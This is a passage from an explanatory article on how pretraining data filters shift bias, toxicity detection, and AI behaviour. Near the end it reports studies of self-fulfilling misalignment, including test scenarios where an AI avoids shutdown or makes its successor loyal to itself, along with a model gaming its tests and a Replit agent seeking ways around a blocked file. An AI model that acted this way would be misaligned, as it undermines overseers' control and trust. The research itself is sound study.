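| Obscene-word list | 97.7% | 95.8% | up 2% |
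| Hate-speech classifier | 99.7% | 99.1% | up 0.6% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 84.9% | 87.3% | down 3% |
| Resemblance to pages recommended on Reddit | 55.4% | 66.9% | down 17% |
| Match between caption and image | about 29% | about 25% | up 15% |

The caption filter moved the odds further than OpenAI's filters did because it keeps so little of the data, even though its two retention rates differ by only about four percentage points and OpenAI's differ by eight. The two largest shifts in the table both come from filters that nobody designed with men and women, or harm, in mind.

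A developer who relies only on a quality filter to remove harmful text may make that text more common in the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more frequent in the filtered data. The classifier modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones.

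The caption filter also strengthened a link between being female and being young that the raw collection already contained. Among the youngest faces, the software labelled more as female than male, and the female faces were more likely to pass the filter. Above the age of 20, male faces were more numerous and more likely to pass. The filter kept captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" at lower rates than captions with other identity words. It also kept 48% of English-language pairs against 30% of pairs overall, which is unsurprising for a scoring model trained on English captions. It's hard to say whether any of these deletions were correct, because Hong and colleagues note that some groups' pictures may come from websites that write better captions, and they did not test whether the rejected captions were worse.

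### Correct and mistaken deletions

The distinction between mistaken and correct deletions matters more for a harm filter, because even a classifier that made no mistakes would change frequencies. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. For men, the occupations resembled those in the original sample. For Western women, the most frequently removed occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Some of the gap between women and men therefore comes from deletions that were correct, at least by the filters' own standard.

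In the best-known study of mistaken deletions, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues reconstructed what the list of obscene words had removed from C4. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list disproportionately removes long pages as well as obscene ones. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

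Words for sexual orientation were the identity terms most likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. That is a high error rate, but most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, so even a filter that made no mistakes would have made both words rarer.

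Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2% of pages in English associated with white speakers. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African-American English, but the word list accounts for a modest part of that scarcity. The removal rates imply a share of about 0.11%, or roughly one page in 900, before the word list was applied. These estimates are rough because the dialect model was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages.

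A June 2026 audit shows how much the error rate depends on who judges the filters' decisions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) over sentences from about 103,000 web pages. In total, 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one filter. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether each should be removed, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, including one about how doctors examine warts, which the classifier used for the Dolma corpus had marked as toxic.

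The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for the filters as a whole. The two students also disagreed with each other fairly often (Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Even so, the result is far from what one would expect if the filters mostly removed what people would want removed.

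The audit's figures for different groups are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among flagged sentences that mentioned women, the obscene-word list had flagged 61.4%, against 47.3% for men. The figure was 76.8% for transgender people, against 48.5% for people described as cisgender, and 99.3% for Central Americans. These figures don't measure what fraction of all text about a group would be removed, so they can't go into the odds rule. If the filters flagged only a few in every million sentences about Central Americans, the word list could account for nearly all of those, and removing them would still barely change the group's frequency.

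The guardrails showed a similar pattern. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard, flagged 30.1% of the sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. Two of the three guardrails agreed moderately well with the obscene-word list (kappa of about 0.5). When a finished model is in use, guardrails may therefore disproportionately flag mentions of the same groups that filtering made rarer in its training data. But Stranisci and colleagues trained no models, so their audit can't show whether the filtering affects what a model generates.

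### What language models learn from toxicity-filtered text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained matched language models for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored every page of C4 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and made three filtered versions by deleting pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus, respectively. They then trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each version, and another on all of C4, for the same number of steps. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second filter.

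Welbl and colleagues generated 25 unprompted texts from each model and checked whether any scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The chance that at least one did fell from 16% for the ordinary model to 4% for the most heavily filtered one. With toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 41%. That 41% is high for a model trained on no page scoring above 0.05, but human readers found that most of the high-scoring output from heavily detoxified models wasn't toxic. Many of these false alarms involved identity terms, and 30.2% of the high-scoring texts from the most filtered model contained the word "gay".

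Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for some kinds of text than others. Under the strictest filter, the loss per token rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on pages scoring below 0.1 and from 2.62 to 3.52 on pages scoring 0.5 or more. The second increase means the model gave each actual token about 41% of its former probability, on a geometric average. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on actresses than on actors. The loss also rose more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for sentences about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in English associated with white speakers. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, yet the loss on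 these sentences rose the most, so the filters did more than worsen existing weaknesses.

The strictest toxicity filter removed 78% of C4, but the classifier scored only 0.6% of the corpus at 0.5 or higher. By the classifier's estimate, then, fewer than one in a hundred of the deleted pages was more likely toxic than not. Nearly all the deletions were mistaken, at least if the aim was to remove toxic pages.

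A rise in loss is not the same thing as a fall in frequency, however. Suppose a filter keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pages of some kind. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model of the filtered corpus gives any such page at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability. For a page of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Welbl and colleagues prove this bound for filters that screen a model's output, and the same argument applies to an ideal model trained on filtered text. If a filter keeps one in ten pages about actresses and all pages on other subjects, and the pages are 500 tokens long, the loss rises by less than 0.005 per token, so a model could bring up actresses a tenth as often with almost no change in its loss.

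Loss mostly measures how well a model continues a text that has already started, and barely reflects how often the model would start one. The 0.17 rise on the least toxic pages is far too large to come from a change in proportions alone. The models had probably learned less about language in general because their corpus was smaller and less varied, and even less about the groups whose pages the filter had cut most heavily. To measure frequency directly, researchers have to count what a model produces, as OpenAI did for chief executives and as Welbl and colleagues did for toxicity but not for women and men.

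Other ways of making a model less toxic have similar side effects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four interventions on GPT-2 after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it on harmless comments or steering its output with a toxicity classifier. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in English associated with white speakers and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled examples. Annotators often misread African-American English as toxic, and much real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and identity terms with toxicity. A filter built on the same labels would presumably make the same mistakes.

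All of these text experiments tested models without post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a newer study, tested models both before and after it. The study compared models trained with and without ordinary text about AI, with synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems added to both corpora, and measured how often the models chose misaligned actions. Filtering out the ordinary text reduced misaligned actions slightly before post-training, but the difference largely disappeared afterwards. The study tested how models predict an AI will behave, which post-training addresses directly. Post-training seems less likely to correct a shift in how often a model describes a chief executive as a woman, unless the developer trains for that.

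### Political censorship as a natural experiment

Governments also filter text, and sometimes two large corpora differ partly because of that filtering. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, but none for the "June 4th Incident", the Chinese name for the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. When Yang and Roberts tried to create one, the site returned an error.

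Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers and places words used in similar contexts close together. Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same method. Yang and Roberts measured whether words for a political concept lay closer to positive terms, such as "stability", or to negative ones, such as "chaos". They expressed the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Words for freedom were more negative in Baidu Baike by 0.62, words for democracy by 0.50, and words for protest and other collective action by 0.66. Words for the Chinese Communist Party were more positive by 1.05.

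The result depends partly on the choice of comparison words. Yang and Roberts picked the first set to match themes in Chinese propaganda. With a general dictionary of positive and negative words, the difference for democracy remained, at 0.56, and the difference for the Party grew to 1.39. But the differences for freedom and collective action almost vanished. Baidu Baike seems to associate freedom with disorder in particular, without being more negative about it in general.

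To see whether this affects a practical task, Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's for the best type of classifier, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference in their errors. The classifiers using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia's, and headlines about figures the Party admires more positively. For instance, one of them marked as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did, while the Wikipedia version marked it as positive, as human readers did. The shift for freedom was about three times as large with the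 simplest classifier as with the most accurate one, so a better model may depend less on the associations it starts with.

The findings for dissidents fit the distinction between selection on outcome and selection on subject. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to portray people the Party condemns more negatively than Chinese Wikipedia does. It did by 0.91 when measured with the propaganda terms, but with the general dictionary it portrayed them more positively, by 0.50. They attribute this to Baidu Baike containing too little about these people for the embeddings to place them reliably. Chinese Wikipedia, though much smaller, had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 dissidents. Censors had removed most of the text about the dissidents, so the model learned mostly noise about them, whereas it learned a slant on democracy from the plentiful one-sided text that censors had allowed.

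This experiment is weaker than OpenAI's because it compares models trained on two existing corpora, with no uncensored version of Baidu Baike as a baseline. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the encyclopedias. Besides deleting content, censorship discourages some people from writing at all and limits sensitive entries to government media sources. The deletions were presumably correct by the censors' standards, so a more accurate censor would not have left a more balanced corpus.

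Recent studies of political censorship test chatbots, in which post-training can produce the same refusals and omissions as a filtered corpus. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and found that refusals and omissions mostly suited the provider's domestic audience. Either filtering or post-training could explain this pattern. In some cases deletion clearly isn't the cause, because the model had learned the material and withheld it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English, including some about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 11.1% of valid answers from a DeepSeek model contained none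 of the topic's keywords, even though the model had used them in its reasoning.

A comparison of two chatbots gives better evidence that the corpus has an effect. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high to the same questions. In Traditional Chinese, 2.42% of DeepSeek's answers and 1.58% of the OpenAI model's contained Chinese state propaganda. In English, the figures were 0.08% and 0.17%. OpenAI had no obvious reason to teach its model Chinese propaganda during post-training, so the more likely source is the Chinese-language text the model learned from. The comparison can't show how much of the slant comes from what censors removed from that text and how much from what the state added.

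## Whether unfiltered text is a fair standard

Most of the experiments so far compare a filtered model or corpus with an unfiltered one and treat the difference as a fault of the filter. This assumes that unfiltered text roughly tracks how often things happen in the world, and that filters change the frequencies in that text. If both assumptions hold, filtering makes a model's picture of the world less accurate. There is good evidence that filters change the frequencies, though many of the changes are small. The first assumption is much weaker, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen.

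### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this mismatch reporting bias. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Writers mentioned someone being late 15 times as often as someone being on time, and eyes about 390 times as often as spleens.

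Crashes allow a more exact comparison because there are statistics on how many occurred. The last column of the table gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

These ratios are rough because the web text also covers crashes in other years and countries, but a plane crash got something like 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Writers' choices about what to cover can skew text far more than a filter does. In the earlier comparison, no filter shifted the odds of a man versus a woman by more than 17%.

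Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. The first is that speakers, as the philosopher Paul Grice held, give listeners only as much information as they need, so people rarely write that a man has two legs. The second is that people pass on what they find interesting. The web text mentions red hair nearly two thirds as often as brown hair, although red hair is much rarer. The bias differs between encyclopedias, novels and sports pages, so a quality filter that changes the mix of genres will also change the mix of reporting biases.

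Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A program that counts phrases misses this evidence, but a language model might learn from it.

### How far models correct for it

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 openings such as "The person is" and compared the models' scores for various verbs with how often each action happens in an American's lifetime. A person takes about 660 million breaths, while about one death in 229 is a murder. Yet the web text mentioned being murdered 8.5 times as often as breathing. Shwartz and Choi put the ratio at 2.5 in BERT, 4.6 in GPT-2 and 9.7 in RoBERTa, so BERT and GPT-2 reduced this part of the bias but were still far from the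 real frequencies. Across all the actions, however, each model's scores were further from the real frequencies than the raw phrase counts were. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 3.08 to 3.77 for the models and 2.94 for the counts.

This test is a harsh standard for the models, because hardly anyone who starts a sentence with "The person is" continues with "breathing", and a model that predicts text well shouldn't either. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores don't represent frequencies.

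Later researchers tested models on the typical colours of objects, where the right answer is easier to establish. Shwartz and Choi had also tried this, using Wikipedia as the reference, but the colour Wikipedia most often attached to "banana" was green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that such a reference has its own reporting bias, and uses human judgments instead. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on colour questions. They concluded that very large models can overcome some of the reporting biases that smaller ones amplify, namely those that come from which words tend to appear close together.

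Larger models and more training data may not help with facts that writers rarely state. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies models trained on images with captions and attributes their weakness at some basic kinds of reasoning to reporting bias. Increasing model and data size did not fix this in its experiments, though it notes that the trend might not hold at much larger scales. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias also makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

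Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether models know population statistics, in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. Using ten datasets about the US population, covering health, income, crime and other subjects, they asked models questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and compared the probability the models gave each answer with the survey figures. The models did poorly overall, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models don't naturally absorb real-world statistics.

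Some of that poor showing may come from the way they asked. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text will output "heads" as often as writers do. A model meant to answer correctly should output "heads" every time, since that guess is right most often. Neither model's word probabilities equal 60%, even if both have learned the true figure. In the same way, a model that had learned that a minority of 16-year-olds had tried marijuana might always answer "no", and its benchmark score would wrongly suggest ignorance. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability outright.

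### When a filter corrects the text

Reporting and filtering are two selections in a row, so the odds rule applies twice. Let $R$ be the number of accounts that each case of $a$ produces, divided by the number that each case of $b$ produces. Let $K$ be the filter's retention rate for $a$ divided by its rate for $b$. Then

$$\text{odds in the kept text}=\text{odds in the world}\times R\times K$$

Unfiltered text is off by a factor of $R$, and filtered text by a factor of $RK$. If writers over-report $a$, then $R > 1$, and the filtered text is closer to the truth whenever $K$ is between $1/R^2$ and 1.

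Suppose an illness kills 1% of patients, but 10% of the accounts of it describe a death. The odds of death are one to 99 in the world and one to nine in the text, so $R$ is 11. The distress filter from the earlier drug example, which keeps 20% of fatal accounts and 90% of the others, lowers the apparent death rate to 2.4%. In that example the true rate was 10%, so 2.4% was a serious error, but here the filter removes most of the error. It would do worse than no filter only if it kept fatal accounts at less than 1/121 of the rate for the others, as it would if it deleted every fatal account.

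Filters against violence may fairly often correct a bias in this way, because they delete the sort of event that writers over-report. But developers don't set their thresholds by looking up true rates, so the size of any correction is a matter of luck. The same filters would increase the bias for harms that people tend to keep quiet about, such as abuse within a family, because they would delete mentions of something already under-reported. The Reddit-based quality filter also raised women's share of the mentions of Western people by accident, bringing it closer to their share of the population.

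A matched pair therefore measures how much a filter changed a model. Determining whether the change was an error also requires the true rate, which few of the experiments described so far include.

### The corpus, the world and the situations of use

A model's probabilities can be accurate in at least three senses. They can match the unfiltered corpus, the world, or the situations in which people use the model.

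Filtering nearly always makes a model worse by the corpus standard, because a model has the lowest loss on unfiltered text when it matches that text's distribution. Welbl and colleagues found that filtered models predicted ordinary web pages less well, but some loss of this kind was bound to appear.

Most people who worry that filtering distorts a model's picture of the world have the world standard in mind. Applying it requires outside evidence, such as accident statistics or a population survey, which often doesn't exist. It's also unclear how to apply it to a request for a picture of "a ceo". OpenAI's unfiltered model drew more men than women, but that doesn't make its proportion right. One could compare it with the proportion of women among actual chief executives, but someone who wants a single illustration isn't asking about that proportion.

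When a model is in use, the frequencies that matter are those among the people who ask and the things they ask about. Plečko and colleagues describe a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue who gives a chatbot her weight and smoking status and asks how likely she is to have diabetes. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 women like her have it and 70 of those already know. The 70 have little reason to ask, which leaves 30 undiagnosed women and 900 without the disease. If fatigue is twice as common among the undiagnosed, the odds among tired women who might ask are 60 to 900, a probability of about 6%. The population rate is 10%. The rate in online accounts of unexplained tiredness could be far higher than either, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to write.

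Sometimes the corpus matters because it resembles the text a model encounters in use. Many people write to chatbots in African-American English, so a filter that makes a model worse at predicting that dialect may also make it worse at understanding them. This objection to the filter doesn't depend on whether the dialect is fairly represented in unfiltered text.

### Text about AI

Text about AI is harder to judge by any of these standards, because a model may act on what it learns about how AI systems act. Reporting bias is probably severe here, since fiction has long featured machines that turn on their makers, while a program that does its job offers little material for a story. Some researchers suspect that such text causes self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model given the role of an AI assistant acts against what its developers or users intend because its training text portrays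 AI systems as behaving that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a controlled test of this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens in a final phase called midtraining, which included longer and higher-quality documents. One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

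The filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "dangerous". The researchers tuned it to catch all 230 labelled examples of AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed. Such a broad filter also removes neutral and favourable text. One deleted article described a robot that searches for land mines and a public discussion of military ethics.

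The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's own. The misaligned option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents around the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

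The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All four models received the same post-training, and the figures from after post-training come from tests in which the model was first told it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Training text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after |
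|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, plus accounts of misconduct | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus accounts of good conduct | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, filtering nearly halved the odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions. A lack of information about how AI systems behave wouldn't explain this on its own, since it should move a model towards 50%. Perhaps the filtered model answered based on how people usually behave in the remaining text. In personality tests, however, it did move towards chance, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as Machiavellianism.

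Part of the gap may come from models favouring whichever option is listed first. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model favoured the first option most strongly, which would have pulled its score up towards 50%. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, at about 35,000 dollars per model, so they could not measure the variation between training runs.

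Adding accounts of good conduct had a much larger effect than filtering, and it worked almost as well on the questions with no matching documents. The accounts of misconduct had a modest effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones.

After post-training, the results partly contradict the hypothesis. The model trained on extra accounts of misconduct throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, less often than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. The researchers suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily when the training data contained a lot of it. Timing also mattered, as a model given such accounts only in the final billion tokens of training chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 43% afterwards. On the article questions, the benefit of filtering shrank after post-training from 14 percentage points to 6,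 or to 4 when the test included no description of the model.

All four models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after they were fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

### Objections and later tests

Doubts about the hypothesis predate this experiment. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) replies to readers who feared that the group's own scenario about misaligned AI might help cause what it described. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that one more story would make almost no difference. As evidence it cites an Anthropic experiment in which training a model on fake documents about Claude gaming its tests made the model do so more often, but even simple post-training then removed most of the effect. It adds that if misalignment can be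 self-fulfilling, good behaviour should be too.

*Alignment Pretraining* strongly supports that last point. It also suggests that a single scenario makes no measurable difference, since five billion extra tokens about misconduct changed the score by only six points. But models given identical post-training scored 34% and 9%, which shows that pretraining can matter more than the group expected, at least for small models and multiple-choice questions.

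OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing the same synthetic documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about AIs behaving well, another on the same amount about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked as the hypothesis predicts, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on the documents usually scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct of any kind may make the issue more salient to a model, however the AI in the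 documents ends up behaving.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters using an invented world of trading ships. In one experiment, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

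A small amount of direct training can evidently outweigh a much larger amount of background text on the same task. The background text mattered more for two charter rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, raising the largest model's rate of following them from 19% to 53%. If pretraining text about AI has lasting effects, they are most likely to show up in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

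Neither OpenAI nor Baines and colleagues removed existing text about AI, so the evidence for the fall from 45% to 31% still comes from a single pair of small models.

### Accuracy when a forecast affects its object

A rumour that a bank is about to fail can come true because people believe it and withdraw their money. Something similar can happen when a model predicts what an AI assistant would do and then, as the assistant, does it. Let $p$ be the rate of misconduct that the model predicts for an AI assistant after pretraining, $t$ the rate that post-training pushes towards, and $a$ the share of the original prediction that survives, between 0 and 1. A simple model of its actual conduct is

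$$b=a\,p+(1-a)\,t$$

The prediction is accurate when $b$ equals $p$. If nothing changes the model after pretraining, $a$ is 1 and every prediction is accurate. In that case, the model that chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the one that chose it 9% of the time predicted their own behavior equally well, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the unfiltered text.

If $a$ is less than 1, the only accurate prediction is $t$. With $a$ at one half and $t$ at 5%, a model that predicts 45% will misbehave 25% of the time, and one that predicts 9% will misbehave 7% of the time. The lower prediction has the smaller error, even if it's a poor summary of what people have written. But the measured results don't follow this formula closely. The model that started at 51% ended at 21%, which was lower than the final rate of the model that started at 45%, so the effect of the training text can't come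 only from the rate of misconduct it leads a model to predict.

None of this applies to what a model learns about other AI systems. The AI Futures Project essay describes how a coding agent at the software company Replit kept looking for ways to edit a file after its operators had blocked access. Incidents like this are facts about the world, and a model that had never read about any would probably trust the systems it worked with too much. Such knowledge need not lead to bad conduct. The model with the added accounts of good conduct had also read the text about AI that the filter would have removed. Conduct can also change while knowledge stays the same. After Baines and colleagues added the 164 profit-seeking examples, their model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

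## Recognising and refusing harmful material that was removed

An assistant must recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and a model that moderates forum comments must be able to tell a threat from a joke. Filtering removes many of the examples a model could learn these distinctions from. A filtered model may therefore produce less abuse but also be worse at recognising it.

*Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post by Jeff Wu, illustrates the worry with racism. Suppose a developer deletes every racist document from the training data, and a user then asks the model for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model has read plenty of essays and probably some statements similar to the thesis, so it may be able to write the essay anyway, and nothing in its training has taught it to do otherwise. Wu would rather keep the racist text, so that the model learns what racism is, and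 use fine-tuning to teach it how to respond. Wu compares this, as "a very imperfect analogy", to teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering them from it. Wu also expected filtering to become less effective as models improve, because a better model can infer the intent behind a request even when it has seen nothing like it in training.

If Wu is right, filtered models should be worse at recognising harmful text and harder to train to respond to it well. Researchers have since tested both predictions on models with one to two billion parameters. The predictions held up better when the filter removed toxic language than when it removed a subject.

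### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold, which they varied between 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The two corpora were a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter and the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, code and research papers.

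A threshold of 0.7 removed about as much of C4 here as a threshold of 0.2 did for Welbl and colleagues, whose copy already excluded pages containing words on a blocklist.

To measure detection, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and tested it on new examples. Any remaining deficit therefore persisted despite direct training on the task. Social Bias Frames tests for offensive language, ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains deliberately difficult hate speech collected in several rounds. The table shows the results for C4, with detection scores out of 100. The last column shows the change in a combined measure of how much toxic text the model generates.

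| Documents deleted | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | up 16% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | – |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | down 9% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | down 24% |
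| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | down 35% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | down 52% |
| Any word on the obscene-word list | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | down 26% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but lowered DynaHate scores by 7 to 9 points. The milder filters lowered them only slightly. ToxiGen scores hardly changed under any filter, perhaps because much of the hate in ToxiGen is implicit. Perspective API may give such text a low score, in which case the filters would have left it in the corpus.

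The smaller corpus doesn't easily explain the fall in detection. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality instead of toxicity, they kept as little as 46% of the data, and detection improved slightly. Experiments that removed whole sources from the Pile also suggest that the content of the removed text matters. Models trained without books, which are 7% of the Pile and its most toxic source, had a 6.2% drop in toxic output and a 1.3% drop in detection scores.

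The best detection came from the inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic 8% of C4. This gain is less certain than the loss from strict filtering. Longpre and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, but their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on round 3 of DynaHate. The inverse filter beats both sets on all four tests, though in one case by only 0.1 points. The loss of 7 to 9 points on DynaHate from strict filtering is far larger than the differences between the two sets.

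Longpre and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that quality filtering raised models' toxic output by 7% to 11%. They deleted the documents that scored lowest on the classifier Google had applied to the training data for its PaLM and GLaM models. This classifier favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. One plausible reason for the increase is that books score highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality classifiers kept harmful sentences at above-average rates fits this explanation. But deleting the highest-scoring text instead also raised toxic output by about 10%, so the content of that text can't fully explain the increase. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the increase shrinks to between 3% and 6% if I measure it against the other set of scores for unfiltered C4.

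Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity over low toxicity in its output during pretraining, because later methods can curb what a model generates. They tested the models without applying those methods, so their experiment can't show whether a model that recognises toxicity better is also easier to correct.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

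Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested that directly. Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

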